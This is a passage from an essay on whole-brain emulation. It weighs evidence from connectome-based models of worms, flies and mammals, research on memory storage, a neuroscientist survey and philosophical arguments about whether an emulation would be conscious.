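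The first two studies both calculated synergy as if the signals followed a joint bell curve, a distribution that the pair correlations determine completely. Their synergy therefore cannot contain any high-order interaction of the kind Schneidman and colleagues were looking for. Simple addition is enough to produce synergy of this sort. If one region's activity is the sum of the activity of two independent and equally variable regions, either of the two accounts for half of its variation, and both together account for all of it.

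Blood flow is also a poor guide to mechanism. It responds over several seconds, hundreds of times longer than the windows used for spikes, and breathing or head movement can change the signal in many regions at once. Dividing the cortex's 16 billion neurons among 200 regions gives 80 million neurons per region. A very coarse model might reproduce whatever dependence remains after averaging over that many neurons. The scans are therefore evidence against describing the brain by pairs of regions alone, but they do not directly show whether a model needs to include neurons, let alone molecules.

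### What survives averaging

Meshulam and colleagues (2019) combined the activity of individual neurons rather than relying on blood flow. They used a recording of more than a thousand neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, from mice running along a virtual track. They paired each neuron with the one whose activity correlated most with its own, added the activity of the two together, and treated the sum as a new unit. Repeating this gave groups of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

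If the neurons were independent, the variance of a group's total activity would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, K. If they all did the same thing, it would grow as K². Meshulam and colleagues found that the variance followed a regular pattern, growing roughly as K^1.4. In a group of 256 neurons, fluctuations in the average are therefore about five times smaller than in a single neuron, compared with sixteen times smaller if the neurons were independent. The distribution of group activity also settled into a stable shape that was not a bell curve.

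This regularity may not come from interactions between the neurons. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2021) simulated neurons that had no connections to one another and responded only to a few slowly changing shared signals. Averaging these neurons in the same way gave similar scaling. The scaling also isn't a working coarse model, because it describes how variable the groups are but doesn't provide a rule for predicting a group's next state from the present state of the groups, like the coarse rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata.

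Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, makes a much bolder case for simple models. He predicted whether a neuron was active from which other neurons were active in the same time window. Each of those active neurons added or subtracted a fixed amount, and the total determined the probability that the predicted neuron was active. For a typical neuron in the mouse hippocampus, 214 of the 1,484 others were enough to explain over 90% of its variability. The models explained 91% of a typical neuron's variability in mouse visual cortex and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. The hippocampal models also correctly predicted 99.85% of the triplet correlations that he checked, although he had not fitted them to triplets.

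These results may not contradict those of Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of several layers to imitate one pyramidal cell. Beniaguev's team predicted spikes to the millisecond from thousands of individual synapses, while Lynn used the simultaneous activity of other cells. Some of those cells may be useful predictors because they share an input with the neuron or receive its output. Lynn warns that his weights are not necessarily synaptic strengths.

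Dehghani constructed an imaginary neuron to show how both results could be true. It has two branches with three synapses each and normally fires with a probability of 6%. The probability rises by 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three synapses are active, so the neuron's firing depends on triplets by design. He then calculated what observers would find at different levels of detail.

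| What the observer can distinguish | Information about firing (bits) | Share explained without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Six synapses | 0.157 | 55% |
| Total input to each branch, capped at two | 0.029 | 96% |
| Average of the two branches | 0.024 | 100% |

The coarsest description looks perfectly simple because it has lost 85% of the information, including almost everything that depended on the triplets. Lynn's percentages are shares of each neuron's total variability, so losing most of the information cannot by itself explain why they are high for the mouse neurons. But Dehghani's example shows that a good model fit at the level of whole cells cannot rule out complicated processing inside them. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) also cautions against interpreting such models as mechanisms, and describes it as an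 open question whether neurons simply add up their inputs.

Averaging can also make a high-order interaction look like an ordinary one between two variables. In Dehghani's noisy version of the three coins, suppose an observer records only the first coin and whether the other two match. These two variables share the full 0.82 bits. If the observer instead records whether the other two are both heads, the two variables share only 0.26 bits. A coarse model can therefore preserve the effect of a high-order interaction if its variables capture the right feature of the group.

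### Why high-order interactions do not require molecules

Three threshold units are enough to produce the coin example, a purely high-order interaction. An "either" unit fires if at least one of two inputs arrives, and a "both" unit fires only if the two arrive together. The "either" unit excites the output unit and the "both" unit inhibits it, so the output unit fires exactly when the inputs differ.

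Neurons can show a high-order interaction without being connected to each other. Suppose that three neurons each fire only when a shared input and a private input arrive in the same time window. The shared input arrives in 10% of windows, and each private input arrives independently in half of them. Each neuron then fires in 5% of windows, each pair fires together in 2.5%, and all three fire together in 1.25%. A pairwise model with the correct rates and correlations predicts about 2% for all three, more than 1.5 times the actual rate. An experimenter who had not recorded the shared input would therefore find a high-order interaction, even though each neuron only adds two inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

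Something like this may well happen in real cortex. *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities* compared recordings from monkey and mouse visual cortex with leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. In the recordings, triplets of neurons fired together much less often than the activity of pairs implied, and excitatory inputs shared by pairs of neurons were enough to explain this. *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns* cites similar work on cats. A model that applies a threshold to correlated inputs fitted groups of ten cells better than the pairwise maximum-entropy model did.

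High-order interactions therefore count against models that replace a group of neurons with its average, because the average may discard the combinations that matter. That is a problem for Kurzweil, who wanted to substitute simple algorithms for whole clusters of neurons. But a network of point neurons can produce such interactions without having them programmed in, so critics who cite them as a reason to simulate molecules need separate evidence.

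Recordings of activity alone can't supply it. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, concludes that different mechanisms can produce the same high-order dependence, and that observation cannot identify the right one without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed measurements over time, or interventions. Even an intervention such as blocking a receptor would not be enough. If blocking NMDA receptors abolished a triplet interaction, we would know that the receptors cause it, but a model could still represent them with the formula for magnesium block.

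In a convincing experiment, researchers would map the wiring of a small circuit, measure its receptors and channels, and record all its inputs, so that no hidden shared input could explain the result. They would build the best compartmental model they could and test it on joint firing patterns under conditions not used to fit it. Next, they would change the cells' chemistry, for example by blocking an enzyme that modifies synaptic proteins, while keeping the inputs the same. The experiment would show that the model needs chemical concentrations if the joint patterns changed in a way that a model with concentrations could reproduce but the original model could not, however its parameters were adjusted. It would show that the model needs individual molecules only if the concentration model also failed, even with the right amount of random fluctuation added, and a model that follows the molecules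 succeeded. The failure would also have to affect something the animal does, since a model can get some firing patterns wrong without losing any ability.

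## Testing models of whole nervous systems

Biologists have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly, and modellers have used them to build working models that contain no individual molecules. If these models leave out something essential, comparing them with the living animal should reveal mistakes. But the comparison has to be demanding, because a bad model can pass an easy test.

### What a good test involves

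A model gains little support from matching the recordings used to set its parameters, because a model with enough parameters can fit noise in the data. Modellers therefore hold back some recordings and check whether the model predicts them. No model can predict them perfectly, since a neuron rarely responds in exactly the same way twice. A fair score compares the model's errors with the differences between repeated recordings from the same animal.

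A model can predict recorded activity well and still be wrong about which neurons drive which. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together. In one model A drives B, and in another a third neuron drives both. The two models predict the same recordings, but they make different predictions about what B will do if an experimenter silences A. Silencing or stimulating cells can therefore distinguish between models that fit passive recordings equally well.

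Modellers can also shuffle the connections and run the model again. If it works as well as before, the wiring diagram contributed nothing to its success. Finally, they can test the model in situations unlike those they used to build it. A model that only matches outputs is likely to fail there, as the language model trained on a diary did.

None of these tests rewards a model for being good at a task. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on validating brain emulation, emphasizes the difference between performing a task well and reproducing what an animal does. A program that finds food faster than any fly is a worse model of a fly for that reason, even though it is a better robot.

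### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power was not the obstacle even then. Forty years later, no model reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning, sleep and searching for food.

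Modellers lacked the data to set their parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so modellers often borrow values from other species. The best recordings of activity cover about half the neurons. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm capable of basic crawling, but its signals travelled only from the neurons to the body.

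In 2024, Zhao and colleagues connected a simulated worm's nervous system, body and environment in a closed loop, in a model called BAAIWorm. The model has 136 compartmental neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The simulated worm senses a chemical and crawls towards it in a realistic zigzag. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from neurons with similar functions.

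They also compared the correlations between neurons in the model with those in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is not small. This error also measures how well the model fits the data more than how well it predicts new data, because they had adjusted the synapses to reproduce recorded activity.

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the neurons' branches from the model, its activity changed and it no longer crawled forward properly. This is weak evidence that the worm needs branches, because a model tuned with branches will usually break when they are removed, even if one tuned without them might work. To find out whether the worm needs them, one would have to build a model without branches, tune it from the beginning, and compare the two.

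*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) reports a harder test of wiring-based models. Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms, in experiments that also revealed the fast peptide signals described earlier. They then simulated the same stimulation in a model that based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on gene activity.

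Pairs of neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more strongly on average. But it predicted the size of individual responses so badly that its R², which would be 1 for a perfect model, was below zero. Guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, without adding new ones. The agreement improved but remained poor.

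Neuropeptides explain only part of the discrepancy, because mutant worms that cannot release them normally still matched the wiring poorly. The model's assumptions about timing may also contribute, as may the use of immobilised worms from a strain that crawls much more slowly than normal.

Randi and colleagues then built another model directly from the measured responses. For each pair of neurons, it describes how activity in one changes activity in the other over the following seconds. This model predicted the correlations in the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, especially when the researchers drove it through six well-chosen neurons. It doesn't represent molecules, but it includes the effects of neuropeptides because they were present in the worms. This is good evidence that a coarse model can capture some chemical signalling, provided someone has measured its effects.

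Later models have not settled the matter. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the stimulation experiment for a core set of neurons and finds that the undisturbed network favours forward crawling. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) groups neurons by how they synchronise in a model that omits signalling outside the synapses. These groups differ from those in the measured map, though the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a direct comparison.

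Researchers can also ignore the wiring and train an artificial network on recordings of worms' neural activity to predict what comes next. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms. Their predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds, and they estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to reach about two minutes.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

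The best-tested model of a whole brain is much simpler than BAAIWorm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, represented 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. They took the number of synapses between each pair from the FlyWire map. They decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets based on its neurotransmitter, which a program inferred from electron microscope images.

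Otherwise, all the neurons are the same. They rest at −52 millivolts, fire at −45, and stay silent without input. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections, neuropeptides, hunger and learning. The researchers could choose only one number freely, the strength of a single synapse. At the value they chose, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act at once.

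When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The model's success therefore depends on the wiring, but a random shuffle destroys so much structure that the test doesn't show how exact the wiring has to be.

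The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. In one test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and compared the flies' responses with the model's.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model correctly predicted the effect of 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The model also identified 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false positive, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

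Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to weak salt. It also correctly predicted that these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, despite the similar counts, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

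The model's mistakes suggest what it is missing. It failed to predict that a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model has no background activity, so that other neuron is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the researchers reduced an enzyme that neurons need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptide signalling, which the model leaves out. Neither error is evidence that the model needs individual molecules, since a modeller could try adding a resting firing rate to fix the first and a slow peptide connection to fix the second.

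These results weaken Myers's suggestion that a brain of uniform neurons could not work, but they concern only small parts of the fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and grooming circuits with short paths from the senses to movement. Even the strongest sugar input activated just 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total. The researchers warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. The model doesn't learn, and nobody has shown that it can predict what a fly will do over an afternoon.

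### Adding a task to the wiring

Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 64 cell types repeated across the visual field. The wiring fixed which types connect and how many synapses they make, but 734 other numbers, such as how quickly each type responds, were unknown. The researchers chose these numbers by training the network to detect movement in videos. They did not train it on recordings from neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

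This is an impressive held-out test. The network makes good use of repetition in the brain by giving all cells of one type the same settings. It also fits Kurzweil's idea that a modeller can fill in missing details by training. But the network is a template for fly vision in general, not a copy of any particular fly's visual system.

This result is compatible with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that networks with the same wiring can perform the same task with different internal activity, because how much a connectome determines a network's activity depends on the circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others. Shared settings also leave less room for error. Neither advantage guarantees success in a region whose task is unknown, and for much of the human brain nobody could write down a task as clear as detecting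 motion.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, with a display of glowing neurons beside it. The company called this a brain upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

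The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a combination of existing parts: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the system goes through the same loop:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on a leg, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
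2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model influences the simulated fly's speed and direction, while a controller that has learned to imitate real flies moves its six legs. The team chose how to convert neural activity into commands partly by hand. The program uses only a handful of neurons to carry signals from the brain to the body, while a real fly has more than a thousand. Eon Systems calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The company also states that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's whole range of behaviour.

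The critics mostly objected to the word "upload". The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, likewise said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the virtual fly is not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

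According to the announcement in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types, so it measures how well the earlier model predicted one movement of the proboscis, not how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

Eon could answer much of the criticism by randomly shuffling the virtual fly's connections, a control Shiu had already used. If the fly still found its food and cleaned itself at the right moments, the wiring would contribute little to its behaviour. If it wandered aimlessly or groomed for no reason, the wiring would at least determine which behaviour occurs. The company's account reports no such experiment.

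### The digital sphinx

A virtual fly can move realistically without a model of a fly brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to imitate recorded flies. Its designers did not base the network on a connectome, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a fly's brain. They could more easily make that mistake when a real connectome sits between the senses and a trained network.

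Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by giving a fly's body the brain of a worm. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, using the connection strengths and signs biologists would expect from the worm's wiring and neurotransmitters. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its legs and body, and 42 motors in its six legs.

The fly's nerves don't correspond to the worm's, so the researchers mixed the signals from the fly's sensors at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They didn't distinguish between neurons that normally detect touch and those that normally detect chemicals. An artificial network, called a decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewarded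 it for reproducing the leg movements of real flies.

The combined model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons were rhythmically active during walking because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals, but a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a walking circuit. Worms don't walk, and a worm has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

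Brunton and colleagues concluded that we can learn nothing about worms or flies from their model. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the decoder. This is plausible, but they did not run that control. In August 2026, eLife published the work with its reviewers' assessment, which rated the evidence as solid for the basic claim that realistic walking does not validate a brain model, and asked for more extensive analyses. That claim doesn't depend on the random network, because one meaningless brain that produces realistic walking is enough to support it.

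The sphinx would do badly on the other tests. Its neurons have no counterparts in a fly, so researchers can't compare their activity with recordings, and silencing one predicts nothing about a real animal. Shiu and colleagues' original model is much less vulnerable to this objection because they did not train a decoder, and they checked the effects of activating or silencing particular cells. Kurzweil's example of a hearing model that performs like a person is more vulnerable because those tests compared only outputs.

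The sphinx walks, so it is still a success for someone who wants the ability and doesn't care where it comes from. Training can supply a skill even when the "brain" is wrong. That is encouraging for engineers hoping to build general human abilities, but it makes an emulation harder to verify by watching its behavior.

### Fish, mice and human-scale simulations

The larval zebrafish may soon allow better tests, because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of its brain at once, though too slowly to catch every spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, wiring-based models already predict activity in the circuit that holds the fish's eyes in position, and models with simulated bodies reproduce the way it swims along with moving scenery. Teams have also scanned whole larval brains at synaptic resolution and are now tracing the neurons.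 In 2025 a group led by Google researchers released ZAPBench, a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the later activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. A shared benchmark makes it harder for modellers to choose a test that favours their own model.

Models of mammalian brains have grown enormously, but their size is a poor guide to their accuracy. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a compartmental model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped that tissue, so an algorithm placed the synapses using the shapes of neurons and average counts from experiments. The model reproduced a range of measurements without further tuning. But it represented about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex in isolation from the rest of the animal, so it could not be tested on behaviour. The algorithm would also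 miss wiring that depends on what each neuron has come to respond to, as in the MICrONS map.

A very different model has predicted activity better. In 2025, Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network then predicted responses to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on, such as moving dots, which is a proper test on new situations. It could also adapt to a new mouse with little extra data. But the network's internal units don't represent particular cells in the circuit, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it can't predict the effect of silencing one type of neuron or blocking a receptor.

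Later that year, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about nine million compartmental neurons and 26 billion synapses. The work showed that a simulation of this size can be run, but not that the simulated cortex does what a mouse's cortex does. No one has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so the model could not be built from such a map.

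The largest simulation has as many neurons as a human brain. According to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which would take about ten hours. The average neuron had about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, which cannot show individual neurons.

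The researchers compared the simulation with blood-oxygen signals from brain scans and reported a high correlation at rest, but they had also used such signals to adjust the model. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons, so many different networks could produce the same signal. The run is good evidence that computers can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, but almost no evidence that the neurons are connected correctly.

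| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | worm connectome, with fitted synapses | recorded correlations, zigzag crawling |
| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | fly connectome | 164 predictions, 91% correct |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | tens of thousands | repeated template from fly connectomes | measurements from 26 studies |
| Brunton and colleagues | 302 | worm connectome | realistic walking in a fly's body |
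| Blue Brain | 31,000 | algorithm | measurements from rat cortex |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 9 million | inferred from partial data | mainly computing performance |
| Fudan human-scale model | 86 billion | extrapolated from MRI | blood-oxygen signals |

### How existing models rate

Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. Their criteria cover how a model behaves, such as whether it works in unfamiliar situations and how long it can learn, and what it contains, such as cell types, changing synapses and neuromodulation. No model scored highly on every dimension, and some features were missing from all of them.

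Shiu and colleagues' model shows how uneven the scores can be. It has nearly all the neurons of the fly's central brain, an accurate wiring diagram and the right time scale for spikes. But its synapses never change, it has no neuromodulation, and apart from their connections its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit. It arguably falls short of even a minimal emulation, because that would have to distinguish more cell types.

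The field also has no agreed standard for evaluating such models. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that combine predicted activity, behaviour in a body and responses to controlled stimulation. They consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their candidates include glia, neuromodulators, direct electrical connections and specific proteins. Some experts they consulted would model individual molecules and their changing shapes.

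They expect the worm to be the best animal for testing how much detail a model needs, because it is probably the only one for which extremely detailed models are feasible now. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure how each one converts inputs into outputs. With such data, modellers could build one version of the worm with chemical concentrations, another with compartments and a third with point neurons and peptide connections. They could tune each version separately on the same recordings, then compare predictions for new stimulation experiments to see how much each simplification reduces accuracy.

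The Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly. A team could simulate all the neurons within that time and still not know whether it had left out something the animal needs.

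## When the aim is a particular person or a conscious mind

Kurzweil thought that emulating a particular person would take more detail than building a model with general human abilities. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated about 10^16 calculations a second for the general model and up to 10^19 for an upload of a particular person. Spread over 100 trillion connections, that is a hundred calculations a second per connection for the general model and a hundred thousand for the upload. The upload figure is ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons but only a thousandth of their estimate for electrophysiology, so even that figure is too low to simulate the ion channels in every piece of every neuron.

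A small genome doesn't reduce the detail needed to copy a particular person's memories, because genes do not contain what a person has learned. Training can't supply that information either. If a general model starts with the wrong synaptic strengths, its builders can train it on any experiences they choose until it works. But a copy of a particular person with the wrong strengths has lost memories, and nobody can reproduce the experiences that formed them.

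### Where a memory might be stored

What a scan has to capture depends on how the brain stores long-term memories. They seem to survive without electrical activity, because patients still remember their lives after operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation until that activity ceases. They also don't seem to need a constant supply of new proteins. Blocking protein production during or soon after training disrupts a new memory, but *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites work in which blocking it six or more days later had no effect on recall. Both findings suggest that a fairly stable physical structure holds the memory.

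If memories are stored only in the wiring, a connectome is enough to capture them. If they are also stored in the strengths of the synapses, a scan might capture those too, because stronger synapses are generally larger and an electron microscope shows their size. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the strengths would add about 59 trillion bytes to the 450 trillion needed to list the wiring. But memories may also depend on which receptors a synapse has, on chemical tags on its proteins, or on ion channels that make a whole neuron easier to excite. In that case, two synapses of the same size could play different roles in a memory, and a scan would need molecular labels to tell them apart.

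Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Serrano, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories*, made the bolder claim that a single enzyme maintains several kinds of memory. But in 2013 two groups reported that mice without the gene for this enzyme still formed lasting memories, and researchers have since argued about whether other enzymes compensate for its absence.

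Even if memories are stored in molecules, an emulation would probably not require a record of each molecule. Cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, so a memory that lasts for decades can't depend on particular molecules staying where they are. The amounts or arrangement of the molecules must stay steady as individual ones are replaced, and a scan would need to measure those.

### What neuroscientists think

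Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They invited experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people who had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience, offering gift cards worth $75 to the experts and $20 to the others. Only 12% of the experts and 7% of the others responded, or 33 and 279 people. Of these 312, 230 finished the survey.

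Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in lasting changes to connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible, because receptors help determine a synapse's strength. Most respondents were willing to ignore the atomic details of those molecules.

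The researchers also asked whether a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, would in theory be enough to read out at least one specific memory, such as a password. Here 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity, and only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

Other questions required probability estimates about a brain successfully preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it.

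| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulate the animal, using recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| Emulate the animal, using recordings from its own brain as well | 62% |

The 41% is a poor summary of respondents' views, because their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The first two medians are also oddly similar, since emulating an animal with its memories should take far more information than decoding a few of them. Respondents may have been expressing general optimism or pessimism more than estimating each case separately. The rise to 62% is more informative, because it suggests that many neuroscientists expect a structural scan to miss settings that recordings could reveal, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found in artificial networks.

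The engram experts were less hopeful than the others about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. The low response rates are a bigger problem, because people who find the idea absurd may have ignored the invitation. One of the researchers also works for a foundation devoted to cryopreservation. The survey is decent evidence that neuroscientists disagree but only weak evidence about who is right. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a human around 2125, much later than the Allen Institute's estimate that a simulation would take a few decades.

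### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

We could copy all of a person's memories and still not know whether the copy feels anything. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, qualia. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that a system that matches a conscious brain's functional organisation in enough detail has the same experiences. He defined functional organisation as the number of components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. This definition is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of an emulation.

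Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the original neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon version feels nothing, then experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which would be unlike anything else in nature, or faded gradually. If it faded, someone halfway through might watch a basketball game and talk about the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a faint pink. This person would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything they felt. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that experience would not fade at all.

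The silicon version might still have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where the original saw red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines two versions that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. We could install the silicon version of those parts as a backup circuit in the person's head, with a switch. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person would notice nothing, because everything they think and say depends on an organisation that stays the same.

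Chalmers presents these as arguments from plausibility, not proofs. The philosopher Ned Block objects that they beg the question, because experience would change during the replacement if it depends on the material. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reports this objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and adds that people can fail to notice real changes in what they experience. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Andreas Mogensen responds differently, by assuming that the neural activity behind consciousness is holistic. He considers his need for this assumption his response's greatest weakness.

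### What fixes the grain

The answer now depends on what counts as a fine enough grain. Chalmers chooses the level at which a system's organisation determines its "behavioral capacities and dispositions". He thinks the neuron level is probably fine enough and that a coarser one might work.

This condition is hard to meet because dispositions include what a person would do in circumstances that may never arise. If leaving out dendrites, neuropeptides or glia changes what the person would do in any of those circumstances, Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to the model.

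In another way, the condition is too weak. We could describe a whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states, and that description would also determine its behaviour. A lookup table could have the same behaviour, like the machine Block imagined, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Few people would conclude that such a table is conscious, and Chalmers's argument gives them no reason to, because he replaces small parts and keeps the relations between them.

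The same problem affects Kurzweil's plan to replace clusters of neurons with simpler algorithms. We can imagine replacing a brain cluster by cluster, but the larger the clusters, the fewer intermediate cases there are. If a single cluster made up half the brain, a large change in experience in one step would no longer seem bizarre. The argument is therefore strongest for models that keep neurons separate and weakens as models get coarser.

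We also don't know which parts of the organisation matter for experience. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) points out that people are conscious of only some levels of the brain's computation, and nobody knows why. There is also a dispute about what it takes for a physical system to have a given organisation. Seth cites the worry that a bucket of water might briefly have the organisation of a brain if someone divided it into parts in the right way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts that such a loose standard would make the theory trivial, and defends a version that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

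### When the hardware matters

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, functional organisation does not determine whether a system is conscious. As Seth summarises the theory, an experience is identical to a physical system's cause-effect structure, roughly how its parts constrain one another's past and future states. On this view, experience exists wherever the integrated information in this structure reaches a maximum. A network with the right physical loops has some experience, whatever it is made of, but one whose signals only travel forwards has none.

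An ordinary computer has the same circuits whether it is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll. According to the theory, those circuits determine whether there is any experience, so a perfect digital copy of a brain might have none. Simulating the brain's molecules as well would not help, but a chip with a physical part for each neuron, connected in the same loops, might have experience.

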